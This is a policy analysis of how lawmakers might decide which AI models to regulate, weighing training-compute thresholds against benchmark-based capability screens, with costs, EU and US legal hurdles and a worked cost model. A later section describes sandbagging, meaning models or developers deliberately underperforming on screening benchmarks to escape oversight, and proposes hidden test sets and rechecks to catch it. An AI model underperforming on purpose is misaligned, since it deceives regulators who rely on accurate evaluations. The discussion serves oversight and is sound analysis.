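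Safeguards can also make a model seem less capable than it is. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system sent requests flagged as unsafe to older models, which produced about 4% of the output. That probably made little difference to a general index. In a test of hacking or virology, the system might flag a much larger share of the requests, and evaluators could be measuring the older models instead. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using models without safety classifiers, which an evaluator can do only if the developer cooperates.

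### Who can do the testing

Trials may be harder to staff than to fund. The researcher writing for METR thought the main barrier to more trials was a shortage of talent, especially people who could organize them well. Trials of whether AI helps experts would be harder still to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success at new research is harder to define.

METR has limited capacity for agent evaluations too, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. A team that spent two weeks on each model could evaluate at most 26 models a year. At that rate, it would need almost eight years to test the 200 or more notable models that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Eight teams could manage this, but they could not keep up with a trigger that required the same test for thousands of smaller models.

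Government has the same shortage. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collect the views of researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, warns that government evaluators alone may not be able to keep up with how many new models appear and how quickly, and would let qualified outside organizations share the work. O'Brien notes that hiring and security clearance are slow. He also wants the government to test models that companies use internally and never release, which would give evaluators more models to test.

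Short access periods make this worse. Bearman says outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions because companies gave them too little time. The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 is long enough for an agent evaluation like METR's, if nothing goes badly wrong, but not for an eight-week trial. A short window also makes negative results less reliable, because evaluators have less time for elicitation.

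The Federation of American Scientists thinks the cost of using federally funded research centers as outside assessors would be manageable, because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. They could add capacity quickly, but they would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

### Reusing developers' own tests

Supporters of capability triggers can reply that the largest developers already run many of these tests, so for them a law adds only the cost of checking the results. Outside groups also already do some testing before release. Artificial Analysis, for example, helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1. If a developer had done 1,000 agent runs at $32 each, a regulator could repeat a tenth of them for $3,200, plus the cost of reading the records.

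Reviewing a developer's own test results works well when the developer has tested the capability named in the law, on the version it plans to release and without safeguards that hide what the model can do. The developer also has to hand over its records and explain how hard it tried to elicit the capability. Otherwise, the regulator can confirm that a score is correct but cannot tell whether a better test would have produced a higher one.

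Confidentiality can make a capability check hard for outsiders to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so a regulator with the same access could have reached its own. But other experts cannot properly check METR's conclusions without the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledges had several plausible interpretations.

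The savings also depend on what the developer reports. A regulator can usually believe a company that says its model has a dangerous capability without much checking, because the company is accepting extra duties by saying so. A claim that the model lacks the capability needs more checking, because the company benefits from being believed and negative results cost the most to verify. Reusing developers' tests therefore saves the most on models whose developers already accept that they are covered, and the least on borderline models, where a screen is most useful.

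Many smaller developers have no such tests to reuse. A startup that has never tested for dangerous capabilities would have to get the software, hire or contract specialists, and learn how to elicit a model's best performance. Free tools such as Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reduce the cost of automated tests. But they don't provide virologists for red-teaming or professionals for a human baseline, so the startup would still face most of the cost of any check that needs people.

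## How well training compute picks out dangerous models

Counting a model's training compute costs almost nothing compared with a laboratory trial, so lawmakers can accept some mistakes when they use it to identify dangerous models. There is little evidence on the precision and recall of this method, because developers of leading models rarely disclose their compute and hardly anyone pays for full evaluations of models below the threshold.

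### Precision at 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It based its estimates on details of the model or hardware when developers had published them, and otherwise on benchmark scores. The estimates based on benchmark scores cannot be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because making them requires assuming that it does.

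Developers' reports on their own models at release are the best public evidence of which models are dangerous. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Anthropic has a similar level that requires stronger safeguards.

| Model | Training compute | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | Undisclosed; outside estimates exceed 10^26 | Below High |
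| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Undisclosed | Could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so applied them |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Undisclosed; outside estimates are lower than for GPT-4.5 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | About 3 × 10^24, calculated from 2.1 million reported chip-hours at 40% utilization | Below High, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be more dangerous |
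| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, April 2026) | Undisclosed | Powerful hacking abilities |

A 10^25 threshold sorts these five models fairly well. The three that worried their developers probably all exceed it, and gpt-oss-120b does not. The 10^26 threshold seems less reliable. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded it without being rated High, while GPT-5 was rated High six months later, apparently with less compute. OpenAI revised its safety framework between the two releases, so the ratings are not strictly comparable.

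Five models are too few to estimate a rate. The developers of Opus 4 and GPT-5 were being cautious and had no proof that either model was dangerous, so counting both as dangerous may make the threshold look more accurate than it is.

In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla judged that 10^25 FLOP catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study, which shares the title *Training Compute Thresholds* with Heim and Koessler's paper, gives their own views, not the Commission's. They think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If all of those were among the 33 that Epoch AI counted, precision by this standard would be between 30% and 61%. The standard is close to the EU's "most advanced" test, but it is only a rough guide to danger, since a model can still be dangerous after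 better ones overtake it.

Some false alarms come from the type of model rather than its age. Epoch AI's search included video generators, and the European Commission counts text-to-video models as general-purpose. A video generator that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if it could not explain how to grow a virus.

Even among chatbots, training compute is a poor predictor of specific abilities. Erben and colleagues report that it can help predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. Rules on dangerous capabilities concern specific tasks, so two models trained with the same compute may warrant different treatment.

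### How capability arrives below the threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get around a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using more compute to run the model. All four have ordinary commercial uses.

**Better algorithms.** Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 27 months, or after about 17 or 47 months at the ends of the range. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, which may improve at a different rate from skill at hacking or virology. Erben and colleagues add that measuring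 algorithmic progress on the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

Frontier developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year, faster than the roughly threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Recall should therefore be best for the first models to gain a new capability, which are likely to come from the largest training runs. It gets worse as other developers catch up. If a dangerous ability first appeared at 10^27 FLOP, a 10^26 threshold would catch nearly every model that had it for about two years, assuming only pre-training algorithms improved.

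Distillation can also weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its parent's performance with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and nobody has established a comparable figure for frontier models or a rate at which distillation is improving. But the practice is now routine. Meta, for example, distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

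If one developer makes both models, the regulator should at least know about the developer from the parent, but Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a case in which it might not. A company trains a parent with more than 10^25 FLOP, never sells or uses it in the EU, and then sells Europeans a student trained with less than that. The European Commission could still designate the student based on its capabilities. It might also be able to regulate the parent, because it treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential to a product offered in the EU. It is unclear whether training a student counts as essential use.

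OpenAI's o1 appears to be GPT-4o with extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, compared with 50%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Part of the gain came from having o1 reason for longer when it answered.

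DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because the company published more. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for the base model, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. Reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. This shows how much ability a developer can add without approaching the threshold, although a mathematics score does not show that R1-Zero was dangerous.

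In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not have lasted, since a year of it would multiply compute 250 to 10,000 times. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, it also adds more to the total that a trigger measures, at least under laws that count post-training. A new training method therefore lowers recall most while it still uses little compute. Some of that loss remains afterwards, because a compute trigger counts every operation equally, even when operations spent on reasoning add more capability.

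Tools and extra compute at the time of use can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI's examples are Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude much better at programming by connecting it to tools and databases, and OpenAI's o3, which scores significantly higher with tools than without. Harned describes researchers who combined six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and outscored GPT-4o on a test of chat responses. Chat scores are weak evidence of danger, and there is no settled estimate of how large these gains are. They depend on what each user builds and spends, which a developer cannot know when it counts its training compute.

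Specialized biology models can be well below a general compute threshold when they are released. Evo 2, a DNA model the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The state laws' threshold of 10^26 is about 45 times higher. In the EU, Evo 2 would probably not count as general-purpose at any size, because it does not generate human language. It would have exceeded the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

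Evo 2's developers made it safer by leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. A threshold of 10^23 operations would still have covered it, along with many other research models. Lawmakers can catch more of the dangerous biology models by lowering the threshold, but they would then be regulating university laboratories and nonprofits as well as large companies.

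### Why a fixed number fails in both directions

As chips get cheaper, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. In its forecast, the number of new models above each threshold grows every year. Epoch AI warns that the 10^26 threshold could become difficult to apply within a few years.

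Forecasts for the nearer term vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007. A regulator that hired for the low end would have far too few staff if the number reached the high end.

Algorithmic progress affects both sides of the threshold, because models above it become more capable too. A 10^25 model from 2028 should be better than one from 2024, so the share of covered models that are dangerous could hold steady or even rise. But workload depends on the number of harmless models as well as the share. Suppose, with invented figures, that:

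- In the first year, ten models exceed the threshold. Four are dangerous, and no dangerous model falls below it.
- Three years later, 100 models exceed it, of which 40 are dangerous. Another 40 dangerous models fall below it.

Precision is 40% in both years, but the number of harmless models covered rises from 6 to 60, and recall falls from 100% to 50%.

Precision is more certain to decline under the EU's standard, which compares each model with the most advanced ones, because only a limited number of models can be near the frontier, however many exceed 10^25 FLOP.

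The EU's AI Office has limited staff to deal with the models a compute threshold covers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The unit would have at least one person per model if the threshold covered 33 models, but each person would have roughly three to eight models if it covered 103 to 306. That workload doesn't include any search for dangerous models below the threshold.

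### The dispute over the EU's threshold

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update both the 10^25 threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by that August, when developers' duties would begin, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. Germany also pushed for a higher number. Both countries wanted to ease the burden on local companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

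Some supporters of a revision had motives other than protecting local companies. Bertuzzi lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, among experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. Erben and colleagues recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 so that the AI Office could concentrate on a manageable number of frontier models.

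The Commission has been slow to update its compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarizing an internal note from February, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross the 10^25 threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

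This year's amendments to the AI Act left the question of the compute threshold open. They postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. By early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have adopted a new threshold. In its published answers to developers, it still gives 10^25 and says it will adjust the figure when necessary.

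### Raising the number or lowering it

Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would improve precision and reduce the AI Office's workload. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The same might be true of GPT-5 if the lower estimates of its compute are right, although OpenAI treated it as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.

Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models below it. That is a fair answer only if the Commission uses this power. The February note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to de-prioritize, though LexisNexis says it is uncertain whether that rules them out for this year. If the Commission raised the threshold and postponed the criteria, more models would depend on a designation process that has not yet produced a public decision.

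Lowering the threshold would capture some of the dangerous models that better algorithms let developers train with less compute. It would also capture many older and weaker models, since the number covered rises steeply as the threshold falls. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, after trying other kinds of regulation.

The AI Act gives reasons both to lower and to raise its compute threshold. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for adjustments that reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more developers cross it. Article 51(3), which Harned quotes, says the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", which fits an increase better because state-of-the-art models keep using more compute.

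A third option is to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The workload would be predictable, but developers would find it harder to plan, because a rival's training run could change whether their own model was covered. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. A relative threshold also does not help recall as algorithms improve, because it rises every year while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls.

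Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the AI Office wants early warning of new capabilities, it needs to see only the largest models, and a higher threshold wastes less of its time. If it wants safeguards on every model that could help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, and at some point it will cover so many models that the office will need a second test to sort them.

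### Legal obstacles to changing the number

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not reopen the AI Act. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The law sets no deadline for the Commission to act, so the main obstacle has been deciding what to do.

In the United States, a number written into a statute can change only when the legislature passes another one. California's technology department, for example, can only recommend a new definition. Congress could instead let a federal agency set the number by regulation, which is easier to change but still slow. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the agency generally has to:

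1. Publish its proposal.
2. Take comments from the public and respond to them.
3. Publish the final rule.
4. Wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.

The steps up to the final rule take several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. If an agency proposed a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run and needed two years to finish the rule, the threshold would be between 1/160 and 1/250 of the largest run when it took effect, assuming the largest run kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

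Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline in the statute.

If a law leaves a term like "frontier model" undefined and an agency sets a compute figure for it, the agency could also be sued over that figure. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won, but *Loper Bright* has since ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear laws, so an agency defending a compute figure would have less chance of winning.

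Congress can avoid most of that by explicitly authorizing the agency to set and update the training-compute threshold. But a narrow authorization may not be enough if the technology changes, because the agency might have no power to count the compute a model uses when it runs, or to replace the threshold with a capability test.

A very broad authorization also raises legal problems. Congress has to give agencies a guiding principle when it delegates power to them. Courts have rarely enforced this requirement strictly, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for violating it only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect the Court to become more demanding. Under the newer major questions doctrine, courts also look for clear authorization before letting an agency decide something of great economic or political importance.

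Congress could leave the agency less to decide by putting a formula for the threshold in the statute, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The agency would then need a reliable figure for that run, so the law would have to make developers report their compute.

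## Whether cheap benchmarks can replace full evaluations as a screen

A compute trigger misses small models that perform like large ones. Benchmarks measure performance directly and cost far less than full evaluations, so a capability trigger based on them might be cheap enough for almost any developer to apply. The most detailed proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It gives the researchers' own views on how to find models with "high-impact capabilities", the legal test in Article 51 of the EU AI Act.

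### One score from several benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues would combine several general benchmarks into one score. Their worked example uses four:

- MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 academic subjects
- GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions, on which people with PhDs get about 65%
- MATH level 5, the 1,324 hardest problems in a test set of competition mathematics
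- HumanEval, 164 short programming tasks

The full proposal adds shortened versions of two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for software repair and MLE-bench for machine-learning engineering. As a rule of thumb, a regulator would shorten any benchmark that cost more than $1,000 or took a skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks would then require at most $6,000 and 18 days of skilled work. That is much more than it costs to count FLOP, but a tiny fraction of the cost of a laboratory trial.

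A single score makes sense only if results on different benchmarks are correlated, and they usually are. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even benchmarks from different fields, such as coding and mathematics, had a median correlation of 0.68.

Principal component analysis is a statistical method for extracting what the benchmark scores have in common. Each model is a point on a graph with one axis for each benchmark. If scores tend to rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The method finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. A model's position along that direction is its general score.

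Suppose three models take a knowledge test and a mathematics test, with these invented results:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Knowledge, standardized | Mathematics, standardized | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardize each score, so that a test with widely spread results does not dominate. This means subtracting the test's average (60 for knowledge, 40 for mathematics) and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread (10 and 20).
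2. Find the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. For two tests whose scores rise together, the weights are always equal. By convention their squares add up to 1, so each is 0.707.
3. Multiply each standardized score by its weight and add the results. Model B gets 0.707 × 0 + 0.707 × 1 ≈ 0.71.
4. Choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. If the regulator chooses B, a new model that gets 65 in knowledge and 40 in mathematics scores about 0.35 and is not covered.

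The general score accounts for 75% of the variation among these three models. B and C have the same general score, but B is better at mathematics and C knows more. That difference accounts for the other 25%.

### What the study found

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models in early 2025. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation, and the next two for 18% and 6%. To calculate a model's general score, their formula multiplies each benchmark score, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a weight, then adds the four results and subtracts 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

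A developer can put its own results into this formula without knowing any statistics. OpenAI's GPT-4o, chosen arbitrarily as a reference model, scores 0.99. The researchers also offer a simpler version in which the regulator averages the four benchmark scores, because the benchmarks counted almost equally once the spread of scores on each was taken into account.

Nine of the 33 models reached GPT-4o's score. One was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 1.83 although its training compute was only about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold but fell short, scoring 0.52. A trigger at that threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and missed DeepSeek-V3, the more capable model.

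Two models prove little, but there is broader evidence that benchmark scores predict performance better than compute does. The study adapts a method from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this method predicted results on complex tasks outside the original benchmarks more accurately than scaling laws based on compute or parameter counts did. Those tasks were also benchmarks, so this does not show that a general score predicts danger.

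To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only the models that remained would take the more expensive agent tests. The percentages are illustrative, but they work well on the study's data. Nineteen of the 33 models would have needed only the first test, and all nine that reached GPT-4o's score would have gone on to the agent tests.

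The researchers call their example a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model, ranked fifth. A regulator that relied on these results would have exempted R1 because of a faulty test. Other results may also be wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, reportedly solved 73% of the MATH problems, against 48% for GPT-4o, but scored only 8% on MMLU-Pro.

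Hobbhahn and colleagues also checked whether small errors would change the ranking. When they added random errors of typically five percentage points to every score, about 96% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Removing any one benchmark had a similarly small effect. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical use.

That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a trigger must also classify models near the threshold correctly. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just short of GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have put it above GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's own runs of that benchmark, the statistical uncertainty for two models was about 2.6 percentage points, or five questions. The study recommends averaging three runs, which helps, but a regulator would still need to set a margin around the threshold and test models within it more carefully.

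### What a general score can miss

A general score could miss a danger that comes from one specific skill. In the toy example, B and C tie on the general score, so a trigger based on it would have to cover both models or neither, even if only models strong in math were dangerous.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of benchmark results, the first component, general capability, captured only about half the variation in scores. A weaker second component separated models that were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these were Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI took this as slight evidence that models improve at many things together partly because developers work on each of them, rather than because one underlying ability drives them all. If that is right, a developer could make a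 model much better at hacking without greatly raising its general score.

The problem is worst for specialized models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model, meets many of the criteria for systemic risk in the EU AI Act. A test of law, history and programming would not show what such a model can do in biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks measure only the abilities they cover, and that coding tests would not help assess biological abilities.

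The companion study on safety benchmarks, by Vanschoren alone, tries to fill this gap. Safety benchmarks test for specific harms, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger", which would classify models on both their general capability and their results on safety benchmarks. Because extensive safety testing is expensive, it would happen in two tiers:

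- **Tier 1:** Every general-purpose model takes the cheap capability benchmarks and some efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models with low scores and no warning signs are generally exempt from more testing.
- **Tier 2:** Models that pass the capability threshold take targeted safety benchmarks, for example on biological weapons or cyberattacks. So do models intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general score.

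This would direct expensive tests to the models most likely to need them. But Vanschoren's own argument for safety benchmarks is that a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous, and tier 1 would exempt many such models before anyone tested them for biology or hacking. The route for high-risk uses would catch some of them, but it depends on what the developer intends, and someone who wants to build a weapon can misuse a model sold for another purpose. Adding a short biology test and a short hacking test to tier 1 would catch more of these models at little extra cost.

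Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity ones fairly well developed, but describes those for manipulation and loss of control as in their early stages. Tier 1 would rely on tests in those two areas. A survey Vanschoren cites found 144 safety evaluations, but many covered only narrow topics, and many used questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

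Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. These are a poor basis for deciding which models a rule should cover, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus can still be capable of explaining it.

Researchers have since made safety benchmarks easier to compare. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and reports results for 18 models. It tests the items as originally worded, reworded with the same intent, and in more realistic agent scenarios. Users can choose between a model's average result and its worst. For a trigger, the worst result is often more useful, because a high average can hide one serious danger.

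Domain benchmarks have limits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On ExploitGym, which tests much the same ability, the model OpenAI tested succeeded only 42% of the time. A model could therefore be covered by a law that relied on one of these benchmarks but not by a law that relied on the other.

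### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so high that they no longer show which model is better. All four benchmarks in the worked example are nearly saturated. The latest MMLU-Pro score below comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the GPQA Diamond score from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and the HumanEval score from CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results. The MATH score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5, which is more than a year old.

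| Benchmark | GPT-4o in the study | Best model in the study | Highest recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 81.3% | 91.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% | 71.7% | 96.3% |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 97.0% | 97.3% |

In early 2026, only about four percentage points separated the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro. According to its *GPQA Diamond* page, the independent testing company Vals AI no longer runs that benchmark on new releases because it is saturated.

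The effect of saturation depends on where the law sets its threshold. A fixed threshold at GPT-4o's level would still work, because GPQA Diamond easily separates a model that scores 44% from one that scores 96%. But the EU's legal test concerns the most advanced models, and these four benchmarks barely distinguish between them. The benchmarks would also fail if a danger appeared only in models too capable for them to measure.

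Hobbhahn and colleagues would review the benchmarks every six months and replace any that are saturated, meaning that the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum. None of the four benchmarks meets that definition if the maximum is 100%, so a regulator that followed it strictly would keep them all. They do let the regulator assume a lower maximum where some questions have wrong answers, and it would probably have to do so.

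Six months between reviews may also be too long, because a regulator could adopt a hard new benchmark at one review and find it useless by the next. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and that the later Fable 5 scored 88%. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98%.

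Changing the benchmarks creates another difficulty, because a score of 0.99 on the old set is not equivalent to 0.99 on the new one. The regulator could run the reference model on the new tests and recalculate the threshold. Or it could use something like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale by comparing models tested on several of them. The index can compare models released years apart, even after some of the tests have become saturated.

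However, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the threshold to rise as the most advanced models improve. That fits the EU's legal test, but the law could then stop covering a dangerous model. The same could happen under a compute threshold that rises with the frontier.

### When the questions leak

Test questions and answers often end up in models' training data, a problem called contamination, and a model may then do well because it has memorized an answer. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting results on one of the agent benchmarks in the study's full proposal. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the problem, for at least some of the tasks.

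OpenAI also had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved. The engineers found serious flaws in 59% of the tasks, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The same benchmark could therefore make some models look more capable than they are and others less capable.

Contamination mostly reduces a trigger's precision. It raises scores, so the law may cover a model that is weaker than it looks, and the developer does unnecessary work. This is less dangerous than missing a capable model. But if the regulator's reference model has memorized the answers and a new model has not, the threshold will be too high, and the law could miss the new model.

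Regulators can reduce contamination by keeping questions private, as the NSA does with its classified benchmark, or by writing new ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws dated June to August 2026. Writing good new questions takes experts a lot of time, but a regulator can use the same questions for every model it tests.

Private tests also conflict with another of the study's aims, letting developers check their own status, because developers can do that only if the questions are public. A regulator could publish one set of questions for self-assessment and keep a second set private to check the results, but it would then have to pay somebody to run the private set.

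### When a developer wants a low score

Developers usually want high benchmark scores for marketing, but a trigger based on those scores gives them a reason to want low ones. A developer could train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or make little effort to elicit its best performance. A model may also underperform when tested, even if its developer wants an accurate result.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter much of the deliberate lowering of scores, since a low score makes a product look weak. That works if customers and the regulator see the same score, but a company could advertise one it got with elaborate prompts and tools and give the regulator a lower one from a basic setup. The study would limit this by specifying how to run each benchmark, including the number of runs and the tools an agent may use. Such detail matters because choices at every stage of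 running a benchmark can change the result, as Epoch AI points out in *Why benchmarking is hard*. A regulator could also ask a company to explain any large gap between its filed and advertised scores.

Small reductions are harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 in the study, just above GPT-4o, and could have dropped below the threshold by getting about eight more GPQA Diamond questions wrong. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Testing in stages makes manipulation even easier, because a developer that gets its model's MMLU-Pro score below 65% avoids every later test.

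The best protection is to have outsiders run the tests. If the regulator gets a much better result with the method the developer says it used, Hobbhahn and colleagues would use the regulator's result. Officials could save money by checking only some filings, but the penalty must then be large enough to offset the low chance of being caught. Suppose they recheck one filing in ten, always detect a false score, and always impose the EU's maximum fine of €15 million for a small company. The expected fine for cheating is then €1.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would still cheat if staying outside the law's scope saved it more than that.

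Officials could instead recheck every model that scored just below a cutoff, including the MMLU-Pro cutoff. At the study's limit of $1,000 per benchmark, running all six would cost at most $6,000 per model, plus staff time. Rechecking would expose poor elicitation, but it would not catch a model trained to fail the public questions, because the model would fail them for the regulator too. The study suggests using hidden test sets to catch such models. If a model did much better on new questions than on public ones of the same difficulty, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

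## The three designs compared in a worked example

The best choice among a compute trigger, a capability trigger and a staged trigger depends on how a law's costs and errors compare. All the inputs in the example below are invented, so the totals are not forecasts, but they show which inputs matter most.

### The model and its inputs

The yearly cost of a trigger has three parts:

Total cost = screening + oversight + (dangerous models missed × H)

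H is the expected harm from one missed model, counting only harm that oversight would have prevented. The formula adds up costs to developers, regulators and the public, so who pays for what does not change the total.

Suppose developers release 200 models a year, of which 8 are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 6 of the 8, along with 24 harmless models, which gives it a precision of 20% and a recall of 75%. The costs are:

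- $1,000 to check one model's training compute
- $0.5 million for one full evaluation
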